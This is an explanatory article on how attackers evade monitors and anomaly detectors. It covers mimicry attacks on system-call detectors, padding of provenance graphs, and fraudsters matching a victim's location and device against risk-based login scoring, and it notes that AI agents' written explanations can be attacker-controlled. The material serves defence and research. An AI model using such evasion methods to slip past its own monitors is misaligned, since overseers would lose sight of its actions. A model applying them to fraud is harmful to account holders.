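# How attackers make harmful actions look normal to AI monitors and anomaly detectors

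## What does a monitor look at besides the action itself?

A monitor is a rule-based or AI system that reviews what people and programs do and decides which actions to flag, block or pass on. Banks, employers and online services all use them. Most monitors take into account the context of an action as well as its content. For example, a €900 transfer looks ordinary if a bank customer makes it at noon from the home connection and laptop they have used for years, but the same transfer looks like theft if it is made at three in the morning from a new phone in a country where the customer has never made a payment.

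If a thief with a customer's password makes the same payment the customer would, only the information around the payment differs. Monitors use such information, called context signals, to judge an action. Examples include the location, device and hour, the wording of a request, and the account's past behaviour. The thief still has to move the money, so he can change little about the action itself, but he may be able to change a good deal of its context.

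Researchers have standard terms for different kinds of anomaly. In the survey *Anomaly Detection*, by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), a point anomaly is an event that stands out from all the other data, such as a card payment far larger than any the cardholder normally makes. A contextual anomaly stands out only in its context. Their example is a shopper who spends $100 a week except in Christmas week, when $1,000 is normal, so a $1,000 bill in July would be a contextual anomaly. The date is a contextual attribute, which determines which events the detector uses for comparison, and the amount is a behavioural attribute, which the detector compares across those events. Some events are unusual only as a group. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of a customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week, when any one of the withdrawals would be normal.

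Under the formal definition in *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021), only behavioural attributes can make an event anomalous, and a detector should ignore an event whose context alone is unusual. In practice, payment monitors use location and device to determine what is normal for a payment, but also treat them as evidence in themselves. A new phone abroad counts against the customer whatever the amount. An attacker who presents the customer's usual location therefore benefits in two ways, because the location raises no suspicion and the monitor then compares the amount with the customer's ordinary spending at home.

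Under European payment law, payments that look normal can face fewer identity checks. Payment firms must usually apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets them skip this for a remote payment below a set amount if their fraud rate for that type of payment is low enough and a real-time analysis finds none of six warning signs. These include abnormal spending or behaviour, unusual information about the payer's device, and an abnormal payer location. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, confirmed the requirement in response to a complaint that some payment firms see too little of a transaction's context to use the exemption as others do.

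### Rules, baselines and language models

Some monitors apply fixed rules. A person decides in advance what an attack looks like, and the monitor flags whatever matches. One common rule, "impossible travel", flags an account that logs in from two cities in less time than anyone could travel between them. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, noted that rules deal promptly with known attacks but have difficulty with unknown ones, and that whoever writes a rule can trade missed attacks against false alarms. A more general rule catches more variants of an attack but also flags more harmless events. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the network rules that security teams use, found that rules matching a generalised characteristic significantly increased analysts' unnecessary work, although practitioners believe such rules cover more attacks.

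An anomaly detector learns what is usual for a customer, a computer or a whole network, stores this as a baseline, and flags departures from it. Nobody has to describe the attack beforehand, so the detector can in principle catch a new technique, or an employee who misuses access that the employer granted. Its weakness is that it detects unusual behaviour, which is not the same as malicious behaviour. In *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, a review of ways to reduce false alarms, Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) point out that attacks are generally rare but that flagging everything rare produces far too many alarms. Honest behaviour also changes over time, as people move house, change jobs and buy new phones.

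Newer monitors use language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text. A language model can judge an event by its record together with the prose attached to it, such as the stated reason for a payment or an employee's note on why a server needed new permissions. Fixed rules and statistical baselines make little use of such prose. But a stated reason is often an attacker-controlled field, a part of the record that the attacker can write. Organisations can also combine monitors, for example by using a rule to raise alerts and a language model to triage them, which means deciding which ones a human analyst should see.

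The monitored party may be a customer, an intruder using a customer's or employee's account, or an AI agent, which is a language-model program that carries out tasks such as running commands or placing orders. An agent may run in a data centre at any hour, so its location and timing are probably less useful to a monitor than a person's would be, and the monitor probably relies more on the agent's past behaviour and the explanations it writes. Attackers can use AI too. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) warned that misuse could become especially hard to detect once malicious actors used machine learning to evade detectors.

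### Why most alarms are false

Many monitors score each event for how suspicious it is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold the operator picks. Recall is the share of real attacks that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. At the extreme, as Axelsson observed, a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Operators usually set the threshold to fit their alert budget, the number of false alarms a day that human reviewers can handle.

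The budget is tighter than it looks, because attacks are rare. Take an organisation with one million events a day, of which ten are attacks, and a monitor with 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Both figures sound excellent. The monitor flags 9.9 of the ten attacks on average. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless events, which is about 1,000. The share of alarms that are real is then

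real alarms ÷ all alarms = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

Better recall hardly helps. Even if the monitor flags all ten attacks, only about 1% of its alarms are real. Halving the false-alarm rate raises that share to about 2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the assumed rate. People who see "99% recall" and expect most alarms to be real are committing the base-rate fallacy, because they ignore how rare attacks are.

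Axelsson first worked this through for a small computer installation with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson wrote that at that point "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were assumptions, and few test results had been published by 2000. In those results, the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for the scenario, while the best rule-based system came close to what the scenario required.

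Measurements from working security centres are rarer. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses four years of network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, about 115 million in all. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, some of which an automatic system handled. Only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, and at least 27% recorded failed ones. Another 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, where the rule had matched correctly but the organisation had an innocent explanation, such as an old system that it knowingly kept running. Network alerts could not detect four of the eleven successful attacks in the period, so recall was far below 99%. The centre's network is deliberately open to scientists around the world, and a bank or a ministry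 would see a different mix of alerts, but here somebody with enough context could have dismissed about half of them.

The effect of frequent false alarms on the people who read them is less clear than talk of "alarm fatigue" implies. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested 52 volunteers, recruited mainly around a university, who decided which simulated impossible-travel alarms to escalate and which to drop. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. (The paper's "false alarm rate" is this share of alarms, not the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm.) Both groups caught real attacks about equally well, with medians of 83% and 86%. But in the group with more false alarms, the median share of escalations that were correct was 33%, compared with 80% in the other group, and the task took about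 40% longer. Participants escalated more when in doubt, which is safe but creates more work. The result may not carry over to the one-million-event example, where 99% of alarms are false. The researchers note that an earlier study found people missing more attacks, but only at 99%.

Participants in the group with more false alarms spent about 21 seconds on each alarm. At that pace, one person would need about six hours to review a thousand alarms, not counting the time to investigate escalated cases.

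### Context as a reason to dismiss an alert

A team that cannot read a thousand alerts a day has to discard most of them, and context is the natural way to choose which. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, the false alarms came from virtual private networks (VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another place), mobile devices, cloud servers, and journeys that were just barely possible. Participants could use the type of internet provider and an estimate of how likely the user was to have a VPN to clear an alarm. Automated systems do the same on a larger scale. Zohrevand and Glässer describe several methods that use context to prune alarms after the detector has raised them.

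Attackers have reason to imitate any signal that can clear an alert. Suppose, with invented figures, that the organisation in the example adds a second check, which dismisses alerts that come with a familiar device, a usual location and a long clean history. The check removes 90% of the false alarms, leaving about 100 a day, which a small team can read. If attackers don't imitate these signals, the check might wrongly dismiss one real alert in ten, leaving about nine real attacks among 109 alerts. If attackers present the same context as honest customers, the check also dismisses nine in ten of their alerts, and about one attack a day reaches a human. Recall has fallen from 99% to about 10%, but the team still sees about 100 false alarms a day, so it can't tell from its workload that more attacks are getting through.

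Zohrevand and Glässer warn about one pruning method, which reclassifies a type of anomaly as normal once it has occurred often enough. They write that attackers can easily mislead it and so obtain a "green card" for malicious behaviour. The idea is older than computer security. Axelsson cites a 1948 source that advises intruders to tackle a building's alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and will be slower to react. Chandola and colleagues list adversaries who adapt until their actions appear normal among the basic difficulties of anomaly detection. In a mimicry attack, the attacker arranges the attack so that what the monitor observes matches normal behaviour. Intrusion-detection researchers have studied such attacks for more than twenty years.

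### Who controls each signal

How much an attacker can do depends on where the monitor's signals come from. Article 83 of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation, in the agreed text published by the Council of the EU (2026), requires the payer's bank to monitor each transaction before carrying it out and limits the data it may use to do so. The permitted data include the payer's typical behaviour and surroundings, the account's payment history, the amount, date and time, the range of internet addresses from which the payer reached the account, and device identifiers. The regulation is not yet law. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December 2026 and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), and it would apply 21 months after entering into force.

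The list leaves out a customer's stated reasons. Wording matters more when a monitor reviews security alerts or requests to an AI service, so the table below includes it.

| Signal | What the monitor reads | Who produces it | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The internet address and the place it maps to | The network that carries the connection | Anyone who can route the connection through another network |
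| Device | Identifiers and settings of the phone or computer | Software on the device | Whoever controls that software, though less easily if protected hardware signs the report |
| Timing | The hour of an action and the gaps between actions | The operator's own clock | No outsider can change the clock, but whoever acts chooses when to act |
| Wording | The text of a request or a stated reason | Whoever makes the request | The same party, freely |
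| History | Past logins, payments or requests | The operator's own logs, which record the account's use | The account's user can add to it but not erase it, and a thief who takes over the account inherits it |

Two of these signals, timing and history, come from records that the defender keeps and an outsider normally cannot falsify. These records give limited protection, because a thief can wait until noon to make a payment and the log will still be accurate. Location and device are weaker signals, because the monitor depends on reports from equipment that the attacker may own or control. Wording has no independent support unless somebody checks the claim against another record.

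The discussion so far concerns context at the moment of decision, where the detector's baseline for normal behavior is correct and the attacker arranges an event to fit it. An attacker may instead try to change the baseline. Axelsson mentioned that an attacker might try "teaching the system" that illegitimate activity is nothing out of the ordinary. Zohrevand and Glässer describe a detector that keeps updating its threshold, which an attacker can shift by feeding it events that are each just within the accepted range, until it misses a real attack. Changing a baseline this way takes time and repeated access, whereas imitating normal behavior at the moment of decision may take only one well-prepared attempt.

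The defender's repair depends on whether the attacker imitated normal behaviour or changed the detector's baseline. After an imitation, the baseline is still sound, and the defender needs a signal that the attacker could not supply. If the attacker succeeded in changing the baseline, the detector will keep passing similar events until someone corrects its record of normal behaviour. Fixed rules have no baseline to shift, and neither does a language model that nobody retrains on the records it reviews, so those monitors are mainly vulnerable to what an attacker can present at the moment of decision.

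## What did intrusion detection learn from attacks that imitate normal behaviour?

Much of the research on imitation concerns detectors that monitor computer programs. To open a file, use the network or start another program, a program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call. An intruder who takes over a program can do little lasting damage to the rest of the machine without making system calls, so recording them is a good way to observe an attack.

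In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed an anomaly detector that learns the usual order of a program's system calls. While no attack is under way, the detector stores every sequence of six consecutive calls that the program makes. It then monitors the program and counts any six-call sequences that are missing from the store. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) gives the example of a mail program under an intruder's control. The program changes a file, waits for a network connection and starts a new process in quick succession. A mail program is unlikely to do this in normal use, so several of the sequences are new and the detector catches the attack.

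Suppose a toy detector with a three-call window is trained on a program that makes seven calls: open, read, write, close, open, read, close. Its baseline contains five sequences: open-read-write, read-write-close, write-close-open, close-open-read and open-read-close. It would then judge new activity as follows.

| New activity | Sequences of three | Result |
|---|---|---|
| open, write, read, close | open-write-read, write-read-close | Neither is in the baseline, so the detector flags both |
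| open, read, write, close, on a file the program uses every day | open-read-write, read-write-close | Both are in the baseline, so there is no alarm |
| open, read, write, close, on the file that holds the system's passwords | open-read-write, read-write-close | Both are in the baseline, so there is no alarm |

The detector records only the order of calls, not their arguments, which are the details that the program passes to the operating system, such as the name of the file to open. It therefore cannot distinguish between the last two rows of the table.

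### Wagner and Soto's experiment

Wagner and Soto asked whether an attacker who knew about such a detector could avoid it. They chose pH, a later version of Forrest's design, because it was the only such system whose source code they could obtain. pH also responds to attacks by slowing the program down. The delay before each call doubles with every unseen sequence among the last 128. Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of large downloads from a file server and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server.

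They made three assumptions in the attacker's favour. The first was that the attacker knows how the detector works, since the code of widely used software rarely stays secret. The second was that the attacker can predict most of the baseline, since a program behaves much the same on similarly configured machines. The third was that the attacker can take control of the program without making any unusual calls, though they acknowledged that this is not always true.

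Wagner and Soto then stated exactly when imitation is possible. Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm, and let M be the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists if and only if the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

M is usually large, because many different sequences have the same effect. For example, an attacker can surround the calls that matter with others that do nothing, and Wagner and Soto found that nearly every type of call could serve as filler. In the toy example, an attack that writes to a file immediately after opening it would raise an alarm, because the program never did that in training, but the attack would pass if it added an idle read between the two calls.

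Their first search found no overlap because the published attack relied on three types of call that no accepted sequence could include, however much filler surrounded them. The researchers then changed the attacker's goal from an interactive session on the server to a hidden administrator account, which needed none of the three. This time the search found a sequence of more than 130 calls, eight of which carried out the attack. The baseline contained every run of six consecutive calls in that sequence.

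So the more behaviour the baseline allows, the more an attacker can do undetected. A call that the program never makes would still be flagged, so Wagner and Soto advised keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. But the baseline in their experiment came only from file downloads, so it was probably narrower than a busy server's, and it still allowed serious harm.

They thought their result showed that the risk existed, but not how large it was. They tested one attack on one program with one detector, and checked the sequence against the learned baseline without running the attack on a machine protected by pH. They also did not measure how well an attacker could predict the baseline of a machine he had not seen.

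### Adding arguments and program state

The obvious repair was to look at the arguments as well. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that learns, for each program and each type of call, what the arguments normally look like. One of its models concerns the length of text arguments such as file names, because attackers sometimes smuggle long strings of malicious input into them. If the lengths seen in training have mean μ and variance σ², the model gives a longer-than-average string of length l the score

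p(l) = σ² ÷ (l − μ)²

The score is the variance divided by the squared distance from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, this is an upper limit on how often any quantity falls at least that far from its mean. For example, with an invented mean of 20 characters and variance of 25, a 30-character name scores 25 ÷ 100 = 0.25, which is unremarkable. A 300-character name scores 25 ÷ 78,400, or about 0.0003, which looks suspicious. Padding the string doesn't help the attacker, because extra length only lowers the score.

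Unlike Forrest's detector, one that checks arguments can in principle separate the last two rows of the toy table, and it makes filler harder to supply, because calls meant to do nothing often carry odd arguments. Inoue and Somayaji (2006) report in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* that an argument-checking detector the same four researchers published in 2003 caught Wagner and Soto's attack. However, the detector of Mutz and colleagues judges each call separately and ignores order. They state that it will miss an attack whose arguments are indistinguishable from normal ones.

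Another group of detectors also used information about the program's state. When a program makes a system call, its memory holds a trail of return addresses that shows which parts of the program called which others. An intruder's code normally leaves a different trail. In *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (2004), Gao, Reiter and Song measured how much checking this trail helps. They trained detectors on millions of calls from four server programs, then searched exhaustively for the shortest sequence of calls that contained a common attack and raised no alarm.

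For one web server, an attacker needed at least 28 calls to get past a detector that checked return addresses and remembered one previous step. When the detector remembered two steps, no sequence worked. Return addresses help because they distinguish between different situations in which a program makes the same call. A detector that sees only the call treats those situations as one, so an attacker can move from one to another along a route the real program never takes. Checking return addresses added just under 6% to the running time of a test job.

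Gao and colleagues also showed, on a small demonstration program, that an attacker could forge the return addresses, a possibility that earlier work had largely dismissed. They still recommended the check because forged addresses take up space, as much as a few kilobytes in some configurations. The area of memory where an attacker can insert code is often small, so some attacks would no longer fit.

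A year later, *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, by Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, considerably weakened this defence. Three of them, including Kruegel, had also worked on the argument-checking detector. Their technique let an attacker make each call from the place in the program where the detector expected it, so the attacker only had to find an acceptable order of calls, as in earlier attacks. They automated the analysis and evaded the best available monitors on three vulnerable programs. Checks on program state had stopped attackers who only copied the order of calls, but didn't stop an attacker willing to analyse the program in detail.

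### The break-in and the cost of detail

All of this concerns what the intruder does after taking control. Wagner and Soto's third assumption, that the break-in itself leaves no trace, mattered a good deal. During the break-in, the program is still running its own code on input it was never meant to handle, and the attacker can't yet choose its calls. Later tests on four Unix programs separated the two phases and found that, even if every call after the break-in had matched the baseline, about 3% to 25% of all the sequences in the attack would still have been new, depending on the program.

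A cluster of unseen sequences can be enough for a detector like pH to stop an attack. With a basic delay of a hundredth of a second, ten unseen sequences delay each call by about ten seconds, twenty by about three hours and thirty by about four months. An attacker can dilute the break-in by adding ordinary activity afterwards, but this doesn't help if the program has already frozen. Some break-ins involve few calls or none, so the delays don't protect against every attack. Still, the early studies reported perfect imitation in the phase after the break-in, and that result overstates the attacker's chances against the whole detector.

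Inoue and Somayaji thought the field had drawn the wrong lesson from mimicry. A detector that distinguishes more situations needs to see more of them in training, and it raises a false alarm on any harmless one it didn't see. Somayaji had a stake in this because he had built pH with Forrest, but it is a serious argument. The two compared several designs, and published false-alarm rates appeared to rise roughly with the number of situations each design could distinguish, though they cautioned that the published data made this hard to determine. Gao and colleagues had set the problem aside by assuming that their detectors were adequately trained.

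Some designers avoided these false alarms by deriving the model from the program's code instead of its observed behaviour. Such a detector accepts everything the code allows, so it almost never flags a legitimate action. But it also accepts any attack that uses the program's own code in unintended ways, including a backdoor already in the code when the model was built. A learned baseline can catch these attacks if they make the program do something it rarely does. Inoue and Somayaji recommended several simple baselines instead of one very detailed one, with each covering a different aspect of behaviour and tuned to limit false alarms. They accepted that each baseline would then miss more attacks. This seems a reasonable trade for most organisations, because attacks are rare and false alarms quickly use up an alert budget.

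### Graphs of cause and effect

By the late 2010s researchers were trying to build detectors that could connect events over longer periods, using provenance graphs. A provenance graph links the events on a computer by cause and effect. Its nodes are programs, files and network connections, and each edge is an event, such as a program reading a file. If a browser downloads a file that starts a program, and that program then contacts an unknown server, the graph connects these events even if they happen hours apart. A detector that learns what such graphs normally look like should be harder to fool than one that checks six system calls at a time.

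Goyal, Han and colleagues tested this expectation in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023) on five detectors: StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, Pagoda and an autoencoder (a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal graphs) loosely based on the SIGL system. They left each attack unchanged and added activity that resembled the computer's ordinary behaviour. Every attack evaded every detector it was tested on. The additions were large in absolute terms but often small compared with the computer's usual activity.

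| Detector | Events added, simple browsing data | Events added, realistic data |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 250,000 to 300,000 (85% or more of an average harmless graph) | 80,000 (under 2% of all activity) |
| Unicorn | about 40,000 (14%) | 80,000 (under 2%) |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 (3%) | 10,000 (0.2%) |

The simple data contain 100 recordings of one attack, and the harmless recordings used for training show only browsing on a news site. The realistic data come from a US defence research programme in which professional testers attacked a small network, and the study used one of those attacks. The 100% figure is therefore based on many recordings of only two attacks.

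The detectors failed because of how they simplify the graph, which has little to do with the quality of their machine learning. Most of them compress the whole graph into a summary of fixed size, in which harmful events count for less as harmless ones accumulate. In the simple data, an average attack consists of about 28,000 events. If the attacker adds 250,000 others, the attack makes up only about 10% of what the detector summarises. The detectors also break the graph into small neighbourhoods to save computation. Unicorn looks at most three steps away from any node. As a result, the pieces that the detectors compare don't show that the added activity descends from the break-in, although the full graph would.

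Goyal and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker could read the computer's logs and so knew what was normal there. In a live demonstration, the attacker knew only that somebody was using a browser, and he still evaded StreamSpot and Unicorn. ProvDetector raised no alarm either, but it ranked some of the activity he added among the most unusual on the machine, which might have made an analyst curious. It made little difference if the attacker was moderately wrong about a detector's settings. A general-purpose method for fooling machine-learning models failed against StreamSpot after seven days of computation, which suggests that success depended on understanding how these detectors summarise a graph.

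The researchers expected detectors that judge individual programs, files or events to do better, because harmless activity elsewhere in the graph would not easily make a malicious program look normal. Several detectors published since then test this idea or a related one.

Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025, *MirGuard*) trained a detector on altered copies of each graph so that it learns to classify a graph the same way when somebody adds plausible but irrelevant events. They tested it against five kinds of manipulation, some aimed at the training data, and report an average F1 score above 96%. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. The detector's ability to rank attacks above harmless activity fell by less than 10%. F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test data, so the figure is a poor guide to the share of alarms that would be real on a working network.

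*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns what each kind of program usually does and how much that varies. A program that imitates behaviour normal for the computer but unusual for that kind of program therefore looks more suspicious. The detector's performance stayed stable when the researchers applied the 2023 attack to one dataset. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) presents a detector that scores each item on its attributes, its connections and its place in the chain of causes, and raises an alert when at least four of seven votes agree. The 2023 attack modestly reduced its overall accuracy but did not hide the malicious activity. However, the attacker in that test added between 1,000 and 5,000 events, fewer than the 9,000 that was the smallest addition to defeat a detector on the simple data in the 2023 study.

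These results support the prediction that finer-grained detectors resist the 2023 attack. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts, because at least the two 2026 tests reused an attack designed for older detectors. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban did adapt their attack in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, and cut recall by an average of 59% across four detectors that judge individual nodes, while leaving false-alarm rates mostly unchanged. The four did not include any of the three newer systems, so these studies do not show whether the newer systems would resist such an attack better.

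*SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual computers, concludes that neither learned nor rule-based detection has proved robust by construction. It cites an analysis of Sigma detection rules, a public collection that many security teams use, which found that attackers can evade many of the rules with small changes to a command. It also lists defences that look promising. One ties each item in the graph to its root cause, which preserves the link to the break-in that the older detectors lost.

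The survey separates mimicry from tampering. In a mimicry attack, the log accurately records what happened, but the detector misjudges it. In tampering, the attacker deletes or back-dates records, and better modelling of normal behaviour can't repair the log. Goyal and colleagues and Sang and colleagues both assume the logs are intact. *SoK* notes that most papers on this generation of detectors mention tampering only to say that they don't cover it.

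### Valid accounts and ordinary tools

In most of these experiments, the intruder introduces foreign activity and has to disguise it, but many real intruders have less to disguise. Inoue and Somayaji reviewed the attacks in Forrest's 1996 paper and judged that only one was a realistic candidate for mimicry. Most of the others exploited coding errors or little-used features of the program. In one, the attacker made a mail program deliver a message to the wrong place and overwrite a file of the attacker's choice, running only the program's own code.

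An intruder who logs in with a stolen password is in a similar position. The account is valid, and the operating system already includes tools for listing users, copying files and connecting to other machines, because administrators need them. Security teams call the use of these tools "living off the land". In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies published an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state. The group had used valid accounts and built-in tools in the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies also thought it may sometimes have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours to avoid triggering alerts.

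The five-year figure doesn't measure how well anomaly detectors work, because it describes some of the intrusions that somebody eventually found. The advisory also does not establish what each victim was monitoring at the time. An organisation that kept few logs would have missed the intruders whether or not they imitated normal behaviour.

A rule that flags every use of a built-in tool runs into the base-rate problem. If administrators use the tool 5,000 times a day and an intruder uses it five times (again, invented figures), only about 0.1% of the alarms are real. To do better, the monitor has to distinguish the intruder's use from the administrators', perhaps by checking which account ran the tool, on which machine and after what other activity. An intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may match the usual pattern on all three.

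Attacks that imitate normal behaviour can still be detectable by how often they repeat it. Cao, Panichella and colleagues (2024), in *State Frequency Estimation for Anomaly Detection*, observe that malicious network traffic tends to resemble common traffic, so a detector that looks only for rare events will miss it. Their detector sorts traffic into types of behaviour, counts how often each type occurs and raises an alarm when the count is well above what it was in training. An intruder who probes hundreds of machines with ordinary-looking connections would stand out. The method outperformed existing detectors of its kind on three public datasets. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that harmless traffic can also raise alarms when there is more of it than usual. The method would also probably do little against an intruder who makes only a few connections a day.

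## How do fraudsters imitate a customer's location and device, and what gives them away?

Many large online services use risk-based authentication to stop thieves who have a customer's password. They ask for extra proof of identity only when a login looks unusual. A customer who logs in at home on their usual phone needs only a password, while someone who uses the same password on a new device abroad may also have to enter a code sent by email.

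Security agencies in the US, Britain and Australia recommend the method as a defence against stolen passwords. It also protects people who never switch on two-factor authentication, which routinely asks for a second proof of identity. Only about 4% of Facebook users had switched on two-factor authentication in 2021, according to *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022).

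### A login score built from ratios

The best-known scoring formula comes from a 2016 paper by Freeman and colleagues. Wiefling and colleagues think that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn have used it in some form, judging by how those services behave. For each signal, the service calculates

ratio = share of all users' logins with this value ÷ share of this user's logins with this value

It then multiplies the ratios for all the signals and adjusts the result for how often the user logs in. A high score means that the login looks more like a stranger's than the user's. The service asks for more proof if the score is above one threshold, and may refuse the login if it is above a higher one.

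Take two cities that each supply 0.1% of all logins to a service. A user makes 90% of her logins from one of them and has never logged in from the other. Her share for the second city can't be zero, because the service would have to divide by it, so the service assumes a small figure such as 0.01%. The ratios are then

own city: 0.1% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.001

unfamiliar city: 0.1% ÷ 0.01% = 10

The unfamiliar city scores about 9,000 times as high, although the two cities are equally common among users as a whole. The browser can serve as a second signal. If two browsers each account for 10% of all logins, and the user makes 95% of her logins with one and 1% with the other, the ratio is about 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second.

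| City | Browser | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Usual | 0.0001 |
| Own | Unfamiliar | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar | Usual | 1 |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 100 |

If the service asks for extra proof when the score is above 0.5, a thief with the right city but the wrong browser needs only the password, while one with the right browser but the wrong city is asked for more. Matching the city lowers the score more because the city is rarer. A value's ratio can't fall below its share of all logins, because the value can't make up more than 100% of a user's logins. Matching a browser that 10% of users have can therefore lower the score tenfold at most, while matching a city that supplies 0.1% of logins can lower it up to a thousandfold.

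This works well against attackers who don't imitate the customer. Without separate data on attacks, the formula in effect treats an attacker as a random user of the service, who is unlikely to be in the customer's city. That assumption fails when a thief picks a location to match the customer's, and location, normally the most protective signal, then becomes the strongest evidence that the thief is the customer.

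Real systems are less extreme than the example. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021) describes a version that splits the internet address into its network and country and weights each separately, so a thief in the right country but on the wrong network gets only part of the benefit of a matching address. Location still seems to matter most. *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems* (2023) calls the internet address the most important signal in current methods. *Is This Really You?* (2020) started from the expectation that services would give it the most weight, because experts thought it harder to fake than the other signals.

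Makowski and Pöhn tested live services, mainly in November and December 2022, and found that Google and Facebook required an extra check more often after a change of location than after a change of device (*Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, 2023). The result is a rough guide to these companies' practices, because the study used only 14 accounts across three services and Google's response also depended on how each account had been created.

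Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues tested the formula on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a service run by the telecoms company Telenor. It could block more than 99% of modelled attackers who had the right password and imitated only some of the customer's usual context, while rarely requiring more proof from honest users. But a thief who supplied the right city, network and device would receive about the same score as the customer.

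### A market for stolen context

For a long time, few thieves could imitate the locations and devices of many victims. A browser fingerprint, the set of device and browser properties that a website can read, has too many parts for an attacker to guess. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) described a Russian criminal market that removed the need to guess by selling stolen data. Malware on the victim's computer copied saved passwords, browser fingerprints and cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning browser. The market sold each victim's data as a profile, with software that reproduced the profile in the buyer's browser. Because the malware could stay on the computer, the market could also update the profile when the victim changed a password.

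The market was invitation-only, so Campobasso and Allodi asked for invitations on two underground forums where they already had a presence, and opened eleven accounts. The market's operators also monitored activity, and banned five of the accounts while the researchers' software was collecting listings. The researchers avoided further bans by slowing the software and making it browse more like a person. By March 2020 they had recorded about 262,000 profiles from 213 countries and territories. Prices ranged from $0.70 to $96, and half the profiles cost $5 or less.

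Their second study, *Know Your Cybercriminal* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2023), measured sales. The market removed a profile from its listings once it sold, so a profile that disappeared and did not come back had almost certainly been bought. They sampled new listings over 161 days in the first half of 2021 and checked each day which ones remained. They estimate that the market advertised about 98,000 profiles in that time, sold between 20,000 and 28,000 of them, and earned between $540,000 and $715,000.

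Those totals are rough because the researchers recorded only 1,193 sales directly, in a sample of 11,357 profiles. They scaled the figures up about tenfold and used a statistical model to fill in 54 days on which they had no record of new listings. Some profiles may also have vanished for reasons other than a sale, but this probably didn't happen often, since many old profiles stayed on the market unsold.

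Thousands of buyers' purchases over several months suggest that matching a customer's context was worth paying for. Leaked passwords circulate in bulk without cookies or fingerprints, and if a password alone were enough, a thief would have little reason to pay for those and the software to reproduce them.

However, sellers in the 2020 study charged mainly for what a thief might steal. Access to a cryptocurrency account added about $10 to a profile's price, and access to a bank or payment account added about $6. Each fingerprint copied directly from the victim's device added about $1, after accounting for the victim's country and the accounts on offer. Only about 4% of the profiles included a directly copied fingerprint. For others, the market could construct one from the rest of the stolen data.

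Buyers seem to have cared more about the browser than about the stolen login details. In the 2021 data, browser type and cookies accounted for about 40% of what the model could explain about which profiles sold, and the login details for about 6%. But the model explained only 28% of the variation, and Chrome may have been popular because the market's software ran on it. Neither study could show what buyers would have paid for the same passwords without the context, since every usable profile contained both.

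It is also unclear how often the profiles worked. Campobasso and Allodi bought none, for ethical reasons, and nobody could verify the successes that buyers described on a Telegram channel. The researchers cite earlier work in which attacks using data from phishing kits, which can record a victim's location and browser as well as the password, were 40 times as likely to succeed as attacks using leaked passwords. Some of that gap probably comes from the passwords rather than the location and browser data, because a password just typed into a fake website is more likely to be current than one from an old leak.

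The market made it cheap to imitate some victims. In the 2021 estimates, the average profile sold for about $25 to $27, much less than many bank accounts hold. But thieves could buy profiles only of people whose computers were already infected with malware, so a thief who wanted a particular person's profile might not find it for sale. Wiefling and colleagues warn that an attacker could also steal a service's database of past logins and try to reproduce the values in it, so the records that risk-based authentication relies on need protection too.

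Defenders can also read the listings. Each one named the websites for which the profile held passwords, so an employer could see that passwords for its staff login page were for sale without buying anything. Campobasso and Allodi suggest that the employer could then temporarily require a second proof of identity from everyone. It would have to act quickly, since more than half of the sales they observed in the first days after listing happened on the first day.

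### Renting a home internet connection

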